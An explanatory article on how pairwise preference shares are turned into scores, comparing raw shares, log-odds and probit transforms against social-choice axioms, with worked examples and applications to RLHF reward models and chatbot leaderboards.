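# Turning Pairwise Preference Probabilities into Scores: Which Transforms Satisfy Which Axioms

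## From comparison shares to scores: the problem and a worked example

Pairwise comparison measures preference or quality by asking a judge to pick one of two items. Psychologists took it up in the 1920s, and chess ratings use the same idea, with games in place of judgements. Companies that build AI chatbots now use it to train models towards the kind of answer people like, and public leaderboards use it to rank finished models. Most people can say which of two answers they like better, but few can score a single answer consistently or put twenty in order. However, each judgement compares only two items, and the people using the results usually want a score for each item, or at least a ranking.

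For each pair of responses a and b, the data give a *comparison probability* P(a,b), the share of people (or of judgements) that prefer a to b, with P(a,b) + P(b,a) = 1. To turn these shares into scores, a method first applies some function Ψ, the *transform*, to them. The simplest transform leaves the share unchanged. Another takes the *log-odds*, or logit, log(p/(1 − p)), which is 0 at an even split, about 2.2 at 90 per cent and about 4.6 at 99 per cent, and grows without bound as p nears 1. A third records only whether the share is above or below one half. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, describe the loss functions of machine learning as "implicit aggregation rules". The description fits here too, because an engineer who chooses a transform and a way of using it has chosen a voting rule, perhaps without noticing.

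### Where the comparisons come from

A *reward model* is a model, usually a neural network, that gives each response a numerical score. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses those scores to train a chatbot: the chatbot writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training pushes the chatbot towards higher scores. Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, describe the usual way of gathering the data. A language model that has already learned to follow instructions receives a prompt and produces two answers, and a human labeller marks the better one. The developers then look for the scores r that minimise the average, over all comparisons, of

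−log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(u) = 1/(1 + e^(−u)).

Each term is small when the winner's score is well above the loser's. Xiao and colleagues point out that, in practice, usually at most one labeller judges each comparison. The observed share is therefore 0 or 1 for nearly every pair, and the developers never observe P(a,b) itself. The network has to estimate it by pooling similar pairs.

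Preference labelling differs greatly from an election. *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) compares the two. Voting theory normally assumes a fixed list of candidates and voters who rank all of them. Labellers compare a few samples from an endless space of prompts and answers, often starting from hand-picked prompts, and they may not represent the wider population. The outcome also differs, because a reward model has to score answers that nobody has judged.

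Leaderboards come closer to the election, because the list of models is finite. Arena, earlier known as Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, collects votes from visitors who compare the answers of two models. The data that LMArena's *Arena-Rank* software takes in are correspondingly plain: one model, another model, and the winner. The alternatives here are whole models, and P(a,b) pools votes over whatever prompts the visitors happened to type. A split of 60 to 40 may reflect disagreement between people, or it may only mean that one model writes better code and the other better verse. (Visitors can also declare ties, which most of the theory leaves aside.)

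Arena's *FAQ* explains that the site turns votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model for paired comparisons, because it has a long record, is quick to compute and extends easily to other features, such as the style of an answer. The University of Michigan's *AI leaderboards can be trustworthy by following these tips* (2025) describes a test of several rating systems on two crowdsourced datasets, in which each system was fitted to part of the votes and checked against the rest. Bradley–Terry ratings could be accurate, but only when comparisons were spread evenly across the models. Glicko, a rating system from competitive gaming, gave the steadiest results when they were not. Most axioms and proofs in this field assume a full table in which every pair has its share and every share counts equally, which real data seldom provide.

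### What a share measures

*Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines P(a,b) as the expected proportion of individuals who prefer a to b. A share of 0.52 then means that 52 people in a hundred prefer a and 48 prefer b, though all hundred may be quite sure of their preference.

The same number can describe one person who is unsure. Someone asked fifteen times to choose between two items may pick one of them eight times. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences* reports such an experiment, with five items, ten pairs and up to fifteen choices per pair. Its analysis uses a model in which a person has a definite ranking at each moment, but the ranking varies over time. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, apply the idea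 to language models. They had 20 language models choose between gambles and used the probability each model assigned to each option as its P(a,b).

The same share can arise in both situations, but they call for different treatment. If everyone is trying to perceive one underlying truth and sometimes errs, a share of 0.99 indicates a large, easily visible difference in quality and 0.52 a tiny one, and the sensible task is to estimate the truth from noisy reports. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024) trace the standard fitting method to this picture. They object that in AI alignment people often disagree because their values or priorities differ, so there is no common truth to recover. A split of 52 to 48 then describes the population, and more data will not resolve it. They therefore judge methods by *axioms*, explicit requirements on how a method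 treats the people whose preferences it combines, as in social choice theory, the mathematical study of collective decisions.

Disagreement can also produce a pattern that no single ranking could. Suppose three equal groups of people rank three responses: one group ranks them a, b, c; another b, c, a; and the third c, a, b. Two thirds of the people prefer a to b, two thirds prefer b to c, and two thirds prefer c to a. The majority preference is circular even though each person's ranking is consistent, a pattern called a *Condorcet cycle*. Scores cannot reproduce it, since they would have to satisfy r(a) > r(b) > r(c) > r(a). Xiao and colleagues cite a result that with only three labellers, each with their own ranking, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008), in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*,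 add that one person's preferences can also form a cycle when that person judges on several criteria at once.

### Three uses of a transform

People who argue over log-odds and raw shares often don't specify what happens to the transformed numbers afterwards. There are three possibilities, and they lead to very different results.

A transform can serve as a *link* between shares and differences of scores:

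Ψ(P(a,b)) = r(a) − r(b).

The scores are the unknowns, and the method fits them to the data. With log-odds as the link, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which one can also write as P(a,b) = e^r(a) / (e^r(a) + e^r(b)). A score gap of 1 then corresponds to a share of about 73 per cent. One set of scores can reproduce the data exactly only if the transformed shares add up along a path:

Ψ(P(a,b)) + Ψ(P(b,c)) = Ψ(P(a,c)).

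We call this *additive consistency*. Suppose 75 per cent prefer a to b and 75 per cent prefer b to c. The odds are 3 to 1 each time, so under the log-odds link they must be 9 to 1 for a over c, a share of 90 per cent. A link made from raw shares uses p − 1/2, so that a response compared with itself gets zero. It would put the share for a over c at 100 per cent, and two steps of 80 per cent would give 110 per cent, which is impossible. Jiang and colleagues treat share differences and log-odds as alternative inputs to the same fitting procedure. They show that when every pair has been compared, a set of scores exists if the values add up correctly round every triangle. When some pairs are missing, this may not be enough. In their example, the values add up round each triangle but not round a loop of six.

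The transformed shares can also go straight into an *average*. The score of a is then the mean of Ψ(P(a,b)) over the alternatives b that a is up against. With raw shares this gives the *Borda score*, or average win rate. If Ψ is 1 for a share above one half and 0 otherwise, the sum gives the *Copeland score*, the number of alternatives that a beats by majority. Averages of this sort occur inside the fine-tuning of language models. The survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) sets out an objective, due to Azar and colleagues, in which a model π should maximise

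E[Ψ(P(y,y′))] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where y is an answer from π, y′ is an answer from some fixed source μ, and the last term penalises π for drifting away from the model it started as. Raw shares give a method called identity preference optimisation. Log-odds give the same optimum as direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, provided that the Bradley–Terry model holds. The opponents matter in any average: change μ, and the scores change with it.

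Finally, the transformed shares can be the *payoffs of a game*. Two players each choose a response, and the one who chose a against b receives Ψ(P(a,b)). Players may randomise, so the solution is in general a *lottery*, a probability distribution over responses in place of a single winner. Shi and colleagues write the problem as

max over π of min over π′ of E[Ψ(P(y,y′))],

with y drawn from π and y′ from π′. Raw shares give Nash learning from human feedback, a published alternative to reward models. The expression inside is the same as in the averaging objective, apart from the penalty. What has changed is the opponent, who is now as awkward as possible instead of fixed in advance. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, a 2026 paper, notes that reward-based training and Nash learning both have natural analogues in social choice.

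Using log-odds as a link can give the same scores as averaging them. With a complete table of n responses, we can fit scores to the log-odds by least squares, choosing r to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between r(a) − r(b) and the log-odds of P(a,b). Setting the derivatives to zero, with the scores summing to zero, gives r(a) = (1/n) × the sum of a's log-odds. Fitting the same Bradley–Terry model by maximum likelihood, as reward models do, gives different scores, so saying that a method uses log-odds doesn't fully describe it.

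### The axioms, and the word "consistency"

*Pareto optimality*, the mildest of the usual axioms, requires a method to rank a above b if everyone prefers a to b. Ge and colleagues remark that every standard voting method satisfies it in the classical setting, so failing it would reflect badly on a method.

Most of the others concern majorities. A *Condorcet winner* is an alternative that a majority prefers to each other alternative in head-to-head comparisons. There can be at most one, and in a cycle of three there is none. *Condorcet consistency* requires a method to choose the Condorcet winner whenever there is one. For a game, Shi and colleagues require that the solution be unique and put all its probability on the Condorcet winner. *Pairwise majority consistency* requires a method to return the ranking that fits all the majority verdicts, if there is one. Neither axiom implies the other.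 A method can satisfy Condorcet consistency but violate pairwise majority consistency by putting the Condorcet winner first and misordering the rest. If the alternatives below the winner form a cycle, no ranking fits all the verdicts, so pairwise majority consistency requires nothing, but Condorcet consistency still applies. Some reward models are too limited in form to produce every ranking, so Ge and colleagues apply pairwise majority consistency only when the model can express the majority's ranking.

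*Reinforcement* requires that if two separate groups of people would each choose the same outcome, the merged group chooses it too. Anyone who pools votes from two countries or two labelling teams would probably take this for granted.

The social choice theorist H. Peyton Young called this last axiom "consistency", and Dai and Fleisig follow him. It is unrelated to Condorcet consistency and to additive consistency, which is a property of a dataset together with a transform rather than of a method. Song and colleagues use "consistency" for the transitivity of a model's own choices. Statisticians call an estimator consistent if it converges to the true value as the data grow. *On the consistency of AUC pairwise optimization*, a work cited in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), uses the word in this sense. A method can be statistically consistent without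 being Condorcet consistent. As the data grow, maximum likelihood scores converge to the true ones if comparisons follow a Bradley–Terry model, but otherwise they converge to fixed values that may rank the majority winner third.

Dai and Fleisig adapt Condorcet consistency to reward models by replacing the majority count with an average of how much each voter prefers a to its rival. They intend this to capture the idea of majority preference, but in an average, unlike a count, a minority with strong preferences can outweigh a majority with weak ones. Below, Condorcet consistency refers to the definition based on the majority count.

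### Four responses, three winners

Suppose a large population has compared four responses, with every pair compared equally often. The results are P(a,b) = P(a,c) = P(a,d) = 0.52, P(b,c) = 0.40, P(b,d) = 0.99 and P(c,d) = 0.90. Each row of the table gives one response's share against each opponent, followed by its totals.

| | against a | against b | against c | against d | sum of shares | sum of log-odds | majority victories |
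|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | – | 0.52 | 0.52 | 0.52 | 1.56 | 0.24 | **3** |
| b | 0.48 | – | 0.40 | 0.99 | 1.87 | **4.11** | 1 |
| c | 0.48 | 0.60 | – | 0.90 | **1.98** | 2.52 | 2 |
| d | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.10 | – | 0.59 | −6.87 | 0 |

Summing raw shares gives the ranking c, b, a, d, and summing log-odds gives b, c, a, d. Both put a, the Condorcet winner, third out of four, and using averages instead of sums doesn't change either order. Counting majority victories gives a, c, b, d. This ranking agrees with every pairwise majority, so a method that satisfies pairwise majority consistency has to return it.

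Responses b and c have equal shares against a, so their ranking depends on the other two comparisons. Response c beats b by 0.60 to 0.40, but b has the larger share against d, 0.99 to c's 0.90. In raw shares, c gains 0.20 on b from the first comparison and loses 0.09 from the second, so c ranks higher. In log-odds, c gains 0.81 and loses 2.40, because the step from 90 to 99 per cent is as long on that scale as the step from 50 to about 92. Log-odds therefore rank b above c, even though most people prefer c to b, because b beats a poor response more thoroughly.

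The log-odds winner depends heavily on how many people prefer d to b. If five people in a hundred did, instead of one, b's log-odds total would fall to 2.46 and c would win on that measure too. If nobody did, b's total would be infinite whatever the other shares in the table. Removing d from the comparison also makes c the log-odds winner, although d was never in contention. Majority victories are sensitive to changes in shares near 0.5. If three people in every hundred turned against a in each comparison, its shares would drop from 0.52 to 0.49, it would go from three victories to none, and c would become the Condorcet winner. With raw shares, a change of one point counts the same wherever it occurs.

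The log-odds, which so far have only been averaged, can produce three different winners depending on how they are used. Used as a link with a least-squares fit, they again favour b, with scores of roughly 0.06, 1.03, 0.63 and −1.72 for a, b, c and d. These scores imply that 60 per cent of people prefer b to c, when 60 per cent actually prefer c to b. The data are far from additively consistent. If they were consistent, the log-odds of a over b and of b over d would add up to the log-odds of a over d, but the sum is 4.68 and the figure for a over d is 0.08. A Bradley–Terry model fitted by maximum likelihood ranks c first, because with equally many comparisons per pair its scores follow the order of the average win rates. If the log-odds are used as payoffs in a game, the solution is to play a every time, because a has a positive payoff against every other response.

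### Voters behind the numbers

It would be a cheap trick if no real population could produce such a table. Shares that come from people with strict, transitive rankings have to obey a constraint. If 70 per cent prefer x to y and 60 per cent prefer y to z, then at least 30 per cent hold both views, and everyone who holds both must prefer x to z. In general,

P(x,y) + P(y,z) − P(x,z) ≤ 1.

This is the *triangle inequality* for comparison shares. Equivalently, for any three alternatives a, b and c, the shares preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a add up to at most 2. In the Condorcet cycle, each of these shares is two thirds, so they add up to exactly 2. Song and colleagues state that for up to five alternatives the inequalities are also sufficient, meaning that if they all hold, some mixture of rankings produces the shares. Nobody has a complete list of conditions beyond small numbers of alternatives.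 *Extended Formulations for Order Polytopes through Network Flows* (2017) cites a count of at least 488,602,996 inequalities in one case and reports doubts that a tractable list exists for every size.

For the four responses, the tours a–b–c, a–b–d, a–c–d and b–c–d add up to 1.40, 1.99, 1.90 and 1.31. Each total lies between 1 and 2, so the inequalities hold in both directions and suitable voters must exist. An example with a hundred voters follows.

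| voters | ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 52 | a, c, b, d |
| 30 | b, c, d, a |
| 10 | b, d, c, a |
| 7 | c, b, d, a |
| 1 | c, d, b, a |

Each of the hundred people has a consistent ranking, and 52 of them hold exactly the ranking given by the majority verdicts. Average win rates and average log-odds both produce a different ranking. But different ballots can produce the same shares. If the ten people in the third row move a up one place, above c, and ten of the 52 move c up one place, above a, every share stays the same, but a is now the first choice of only 42 people. A method that uses only the shares cannot distinguish the two electorates.

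Whether it is a mistake to overrule the 52 people who rank a first depends on what one wants from a winner. The other 48 people in the table rank a last. Only eight people rank c first, but 82 rank it second and nobody ranks it last. Jean-Charles de Borda, for whom the average win rate is named, would have chosen c, and Condorcet would have chosen a. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* dates the argument between their approaches to the eighteenth century and finds good arguments on each side of an election much like this one. Neither principle supports b, which wins only because the gap between 90 and 99 is so much larger in log-odds than in votes.

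## The case for log-odds: scores that explain the comparisons

People who favour log-odds usually want to model how comparisons arise, rather than average the log-odds as in the example of four responses. The usual model is Bradley–Terry. If it is right, a hundred scores determine all 4,950 shares among a hundred items, including those for pairs nobody has compared.

### A formula found more than once

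Hamilton, Tawn and Firth (2023), in *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*, trace the model to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who wanted to rate chess players in the late 1920s. He gave each player a positive strength v and set

P(a,b) = v(a) / (v(a) + v(b)).

With r = log v this is the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 and gave it their names.

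In 1927, the psychologist L. L. Thurstone had proposed a different model. Each time a person looks at an item a, the impression it makes is a fixed value r(a) plus random noise, and the person picks the item with the larger impression. In the simplest case, the noise is independent and normal, with the same variance for every item. The difference between two impressions is then also normal, so in suitable units P(a,b) = Φ(r(a) − r(b)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The corresponding link, the inverse of Φ, is called the *probit*. Thurstone regarded the normal curve as provisional and wrote that "triangular and other forms of distribution might be tried". Hamilton and colleagues report that logit and probit fits are usually very similar in practice.

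R. Duncan Luce, another mathematical psychologist, began in 1959 with choices from sets of any size. His *choice axiom* requires that removing options leave the ratios between the remaining ones unchanged. If S is a subset of the full menu T,

P_S(a) = P_T(a) / (sum of P_T(b) over all b in S).

Suppose 50 per cent of a café's customers choose coffee, 30 per cent tea and 20 per cent milk. Under the axiom, coffee and tea keep their ratio of five to three when the milk runs out, so coffee's share rises to 62.5 per cent. The axiom holds exactly when every item has a strength v and people choose each item in proportion to its strength. When there are only two items, this rule is the same as Zermelo's formula.

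### Odds that multiply

Write O(a,b) = P(a,b)/P(b,a) for the odds of a over b. Under the Bradley–Terry model the odds are v(a)/v(b), so along a chain the middle term cancels:

O(a,b) × O(b,c) = O(a,c).

The converse also holds. If odds multiply in this way, we can pick any item z as a reference and define v(a) = O(a,z). Then O(a,b) = O(a,z) × O(z,b) = v(a)/v(b), so the model holds.

Any transform of a share can be written as a function g of the odds. To turn multiplication of odds into addition of scores, g must satisfy g(xy) = g(x) + g(y) for all positive x and y. The only continuous solutions are multiples of the logarithm. If odds multiply, additive consistency therefore requires log-odds, with only the unit left to choose.

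In 1955 the statistician I. J. Good proposed that odds should multiply, as perhaps the simplest way to guarantee something most people would expect, that if b has a better chance against c than against d, so does a. Thomas Jech gave a more concrete argument in 1983. Suppose a and c never meet, but both meet b. Jech counts a as having beaten c if a beats b and b beats c, counts the reverse if both results go the other way, and ignores mixed results. The odds of a over c are then O(a,b) × O(b,c). Jech thought this the "one and only one correct way" to compare records in an incomplete tournament, a claim Hamilton and colleagues find "a little bold". Ignoring mixed results is a choice, and using them would give different odds.

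The rule also limits what a cycle can mean. It is equivalent to

P(a,b) × P(b,c) × P(c,a) = P(a,c) × P(c,b) × P(b,a),

so that three independent judgements are as likely to run round the circle one way as the other. Under the model, cycles are accidents of sampling. In the Condorcet cycle of the previous section, the left side is 8/27 and the right side 1/27, and no amount of noise in the Bradley–Terry sense would produce that.

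### Additivity does not single out log-odds

Every reasonable transform makes preferences add up for some data, so additivity alone doesn't favor log-odds. If Ψ is continuous, increasing and *odd* about one half, meaning Ψ(1 − p) = −Ψ(p), we can choose any scores r whose differences lie within the range of Ψ and define P(a,b) as the share satisfying Ψ(P(a,b)) = r(a) − r(b). These shares are additively consistent under Ψ by construction.

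Every model of score differences satisfies the *quadruple condition*, which the economist Gérard Debreu identified in 1958. Under this condition, P(a,b) ≥ P(c,d) exactly when P(a,c) ≥ P(b,d). These models satisfy it because r(a) − r(b) ≥ r(c) − r(d) rearranges to r(a) − r(c) ≥ r(b) − r(d). Conversely, if the condition holds, the set of alternatives is rich enough, and the shares vary continuously, then some scores and some increasing transform fit the data. The condition depends only on which shares are larger, so we cannot use it to determine whether the transform is the logit.

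The transforms make different predictions. Suppose the same percentage of people prefer a to b as prefer b to c. The table shows the percentage that each transform predicts will prefer a to c.

| link | two steps of 60 | two steps of 75 | two steps of 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| log-odds | 69.2 | 90.0 | 98.8 |
| probit | 69.4 | 91.1 | 99.5 |
| Laplace | 68.0 | 87.5 | 98.0 |
| raw shares | 70.0 | 100.0 | impossible |

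The Laplace row comes from Dawkins's 1969 theory of choice, in which a fluctuating level of excitation has to exceed a threshold for each option. Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, shows that for pairs this theory is equivalent to Thurstone's with Laplace-distributed differences. He also found that this model, the probit and the logit fitted Dawkins's data about equally well. That is probably because the first three rows of the table are within a few points of each other up to about 75 per cent, and beyond that they differ on rare events. If A is preferred to B 90 per cent of the time, and B to C 90 per cent of the time, log-odds predict that C is preferred to A once in 82 judgements, and the probit once in about 190. It takes many judgements of such a lopsided pair to distinguish the two models.

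With enough items of varied strength, we could in principle use the data to determine which link fits. Yellott proves that two noise models allow the same tables of pairwise shares only if their difference distributions are the same up to a change of unit, so at most one link can fit a rich table exactly. Which link fits, if any, depends on the people judging and can't be derived from additivity.

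### Which noise gives Luce's axiom

Thurstone's account describes what goes on in the head, while Luce's axiom concerns observed choices. Yellott asked which noise distribution would make them agree. He assumed that the noise is independent and identically distributed across items, and that the difference between two noise terms has a continuous distribution function that is strictly increasing over the whole real line, so no choice has probability 0 or 1.

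For pairs, Adams and Messick had settled part of the question in 1957: Thurstone's account matches Luce's axiom if and only if the difference between two noise terms is logistic. Holman and Marley then found a noise distribution that works for menus of every size, the *double exponential*, for which

probability that X ≤ x = exp(−e^(−(αx + β))), with α > 0.

Yellott proved the converse, that if Luce's axiom holds for three or more items and every subset of them, the noise must be double exponential. Pairs alone are not enough to show this, because R. G. Laha constructed a different noise distribution whose differences are also logistic, though its formula fills a page and Yellott thought nobody would want to base a theory on it. Yellott had conjectured that three items would identify the noise in general, but gave a counterexample in a later paper. The counterexample doesn't affect the double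 exponential result, because that proof relies on the characteristic function never being zero, which is true of the double exponential.

He also gave a reason to want this distribution. If someone is choosing between coffee, tea and milk, offering ten identical cups of each instead of one should presumably not change the chance that they choose coffee. In Thurstone's model, only double exponential noise guarantees this for every number of copies. This requirement is weaker than Luce's axiom and easier to accept, so it probably provides the best argument from psychology for the logit.

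However, this argument concerns choices among three or more options. The labellers who train reward models usually see only two answers, so their data cannot test it. Independent noise also may not describe the stable disagreements between people that Ge and colleagues have in mind.

### What the fit returns when the model is false

So the model may well be wrong for the data. The fitting procedure still returns scores, and we know exactly what determines their order.

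Let n(a,b) be the number of comparisons between a and b, and P(a,b) the observed share. Maximum likelihood chooses r to maximise the sum over pairs of

n(a,b) × [P(a,b) log σ(r(a) − r(b)) + P(b,a) log σ(r(b) − r(a))].

The derivative of log σ(u) is 1 − σ(u). Differentiating with respect to r(a) and setting the result to zero gives, after cancellation,

Σ_b n(a,b) P(a,b) = Σ_b n(a,b) σ(r(a) − r(b)).

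The left side is the number of comparisons that item a won, and the right side is the number the model predicts it would win. At the optimum, the two are equal for every item.

Now suppose that people have compared every pair equally often and that the scores can take any values. The n's cancel, and the sum of a's observed shares, B(a), equals the sum of σ(r(a) − r(b)) over the other items b. Add one half to each side, which is the value of σ(r(a) − r(a)). The right side becomes

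G(r(a)), where G(t) = Σ_b σ(t − r(b)),

with the sum now running over all the items. G is the same function for every item, and it is strictly increasing. So r(a) > r(b) if and only if B(a) > B(b), and the fitted order is the Borda order. The proof nowhere assumes that the Bradley–Terry model is true. Zermelo had already established this agreement in 1929.

Each condition matters. If the comparisons are uneven, the n's stay in the equations and the items no longer share one function G. If the scores come from a network too limited to give each response its own value, the equations may not hold for every item, which a later section discusses. Finite best scores must also exist, as they do when every share lies strictly between 0 and 1. A response that never loses has no finite best score.

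For the four responses in the worked example, the fit gives scores of 0.55 for c, 0.43 for b, 0.08 for a and −1.06 for d. It predicts that 41.5 per cent of people prefer a to b, 38.5 per cent prefer a to c and 75.9 per cent prefer a to d. The true figure is 52 per cent in each case. Both sets of percentages add up to 156, apart from rounding, so the fit gets a's total right, but it gets each comparison wrong by more than 10 percentage points. It also predicts that a, the Condorcet winner, loses to both b and c.

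So for a developer with balanced data, the ranking does not depend on whether the noise is really logistic. The link still determines the spacing of the scores, which affects how strongly training pushes towards one response over another.

### Why wins are enough for the logit and not for the probit

For a general link, with F in place of σ, the same calculation gives

Σ_b n(a,b) w(r(a) − r(b)) [P(a,b) − F(r(a) − r(b))] = 0, where w(u) = F′(u) / (F(u)(1 − F(u))).

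For the logistic curve, F′ = F(1 − F), so w is always 1 and every comparison counts the same. For the normal curve, w is 1.60 at a gap of 0, 1.81 at a gap of 1 and 2.43 at a gap of 2. A probit fit therefore gives more weight to errors on pairs with larger fitted gaps, and observed and predicted wins need not agree.

The choice between a logistic and a probit link can change the ranking. Suppose 60 per cent of people prefer a to b, 76 per cent prefer a to c and 95 per cent prefer b to c, with equally many comparisons of each pair. a's shares add up to 1.36 and b's to 1.35, so a logistic fit ranks a first, in line with the majority who prefer a to b. A probit fit ranks b first, with scores of about 1.07 for b and 1.05 for a when c is set to zero. Such reversals happen only when average win rates are nearly tied, and the two links fit most data about equally well.

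Hans Bühlmann and Peter Huber proved in 1963 that only the logit has this feature. Hamilton and colleagues present the result in terms of a *sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about the strengths. If the list of win totals is sufficient, and results are independent given the strengths, the model must be Bradley–Terry. In outline, the proof compares a record in which k beats l, l beats m and m beats k with the same record after all three results are reversed. The win totals are the same in both, so the ratio between the probabilities of the two records cannot depend on the strengths. Since the ratio is 1 when all strengths are equal, it is always 1. This is the rule about cycles, which implies that odds multiply.

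A second way to derive the logit from win totals does not assume that the model describes how anyone thinks. It uses the table of probabilities with the greatest entropy among all those that reproduce each item's total, because that table assumes the least beyond the totals. Setting the derivatives of this constrained problem to zero gives log-odds equal to a difference of two numbers, one for each item. Hamilton and colleagues credit this derivation to Henery and to Joe, in the 1980s.

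Both results make the case for log-odds depend on the case for counting wins. Ignoring who beat whom loses nothing if the model is true, but if it is false, the fit ignores the fact a majoritarian would look for, that a beat everyone. *Pairwise Comparison and Ranking* (Huber, 1963) defends totals in some of these cases. When the results are normally distributed margins of equal variance, ranking is hardest, for given average margins, if the margins are exact differences of scores. Ranking by totals then has a *minimax* property, meaning that it limits the damage in the worst case. This is reassuring for someone who wants to recover average margins, but it offers little to someone who thinks averages are the wrong target.

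### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) applies the Borda result to chatbot training. It uses *hidden context* to mean anything that affects a judgement but is not an input to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity or instructions. For example, one public dataset mixes comparisons for helpfulness with comparisons for harmlessness, and a reward model trained on both receives no information about which standard applied to each pair. Hidden context also includes random error in a single person's judgement, so Thurstone's model is a special case.

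Formally, a response a has utility u(a,z), where z is the hidden context. P(a,b) is the probability, over z, that u(a,z) exceeds u(b,z), with ties counting one half. Their theorem states that the fitted reward ranks responses by Borda score, assuming unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and unrestricted scores. The loss also includes a small penalty on the sum of squared scores, which guarantees a unique finite solution. The proof above still holds with this penalty, because it only adds a multiple of r(a) to an already increasing function.

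Their motivating example is a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather read about topics other than the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 per cent of users gain 1 unit of utility from other content and nothing from the grant information, while 20 per cent gain 10 from the grant information and nothing from the other content. The average gain is 2 for the grant information and 0.8 for the other content. But 80 per cent of users choose the other content when comparing the two, so the reward model learns to score it higher. If users had reported their utilities as numbers, a least-squares regression would have recovered the averages.

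So a Bradley–Terry reward, often described as an estimate of utility, may not even rank responses by average utility. Using this reward also gives labellers a reason to misreport. Under the Borda rule, a labeller who wants *a* to win can help by marking *a*'s closest rival as worse than answers they like less. Siththaranjan and colleagues propose learning a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number. A wide distribution indicates conflicting data, and in their experiments, penalising such responses made the preference model much less likely to favour answers to *jailbreaks* (prompts designed to get round a chatbot's safety training).

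### The axioms that likelihood fits satisfy

The Borda result covers balanced data and the logit. Noothigattu, Peters and Procaccia (2020), in *Axioms for Learning from Pairwise Comparisons*, ask what holds for any numbers of comparisons and a wide family of links. In one of their examples, a kidney exchange project, researchers asked online workers which of two patients should receive a kidney, pooled the answers and fitted a single Bradley–Terry model. This used a model of one person's imprecise perception to combine many people's moral views. Noothigattu and colleagues call that a "leap of faith" and check the fit against four axioms.

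The fit satisfies a version of Pareto efficiency adapted to counts. Item a scores at least as high as b if a beat b more often than b beat a, and a has more wins and fewer losses than b against every other item. This holds because if a fit placed b above a, swapping their scores would raise the likelihood. The proof needs only that F be strictly increasing. A more obvious version, in which a must score at least as high as b whenever a has beaten b and never lost to it, would be too strict, because it would force a, b and c to have equal scores if a beat b 100 times, b beat c once and c beat a once.

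Monotonicity also holds if F is differentiable and log F is concave, as with the logit and the probit. Adding a victory of a over b never lowers a relative to any other item, and never raises b relative to any other item. For example, with three items and a's score fixed at zero, another victory of a over b lowers b's score. The best score for c rises and falls with b's, and this relationship does not depend on the comparisons between a and b, so c's score falls too. A labeller's honest vote for a therefore cannot count against a. The order of other items may still change, and in one simulated dataset two items outside the comparison swapped places. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) defines monotonicity for a policy that picks answers at random as the requirement that moving an answer up in someone's ranking must not reduce its probability.

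Bradley–Terry scores can violate pairwise majority consistency. Suppose a beats b by three votes to two, a beats c by three to two, and b beats c by ten to one. The majority ranking is a, b, c, but the Bradley–Terry scores are 0 for a, 0.32 for b and −1.26 for c. By monotonicity, each additional win over c raises b's score, and enough of them lift it above a's. Noothigattu and colleagues prove that such counterexamples exist for every strictly increasing, differentiable F with a strictly concave logarithm. Drawing three majority shares uniformly between one half and one, they found failures in 17.8 per cent of cases for the probit and 16.6 per cent for the logit. When every pair is compared equally often, the Borda result gives an exact logit rate of one in six. Real majority shares are not uniformly distributed, so these percentages are a poor guide to how often a deployed reward model fails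 in this way.

Their fourth axiom, *separability*, applies reinforcement to each pair of items. If the fits to two datasets both rank one item above another, the fit to the merged dataset must do so too. This fails for the same family of links. In their example, a beats c by six to four in both datasets. In the first, c beats b by 100 to 1 and nobody compares a with b; in the second, b beats a by 100 to 1 and nobody compares b with c. Each fit puts a above c. After merging, there is overwhelming evidence that c beats b and b beats a, so the fit puts c on top. Noothigattu and colleagues think this is sensible, and that seems right, because neither dataset alone contained both of those results.

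The example relies on missing comparisons, and the logit can violate separability only if some pairs are compared more often than others. If each dataset compares all pairs equally often, the logistic fit ranks items by total wins, and these totals add when datasets are merged, so separability holds. The probit can violate separability even then. In simulations with three items and equally many comparisons per pair, it did so for about 1.5 per cent of pairs of datasets. Comparing goodness of fit would not reveal this advantage of the logit.

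### When opponents differ

If the logistic fit ranks items by average win rate when the data are balanced, then average win rates are enough to rank them in that case. The fit's main practical advantage is with items that have faced different opponents, as on a leaderboard where new models are compared mostly with other new models.

Suppose x wins 70 per cent of its comparisons against s, y wins 70 per cent against w, s wins 90 per cent against w, and there are no other comparisons. The average win rate puts x and y level. A Bradley–Terry fit reproduces all three shares exactly and puts x ahead by log 9, or about 2.2, because s is stronger than w by that amount. The fit would still put x ahead if x had won only 60 per cent and y 80.

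Chebotarev and Shamis (1997), in *Characterizations of scoring methods for preference aggregation*, turn the intuition into an axiom. A method is *self-consistent* if it scores a above b whenever a has results at least as good as b's, against opponents whose scores are at least as high, with a strict advantage in results or opponents. The method's own scores determine how strong each opponent is. They prove that a method is self-consistent if and only if its scores solve a system of equations, one for each item, each setting a monotone function to zero. The logistic fit's equations have this form, since they set observed wins minus predicted wins to zero for each item. For item a, this difference rises with a's results and its opponents' scores, and falls as a's own score rises.

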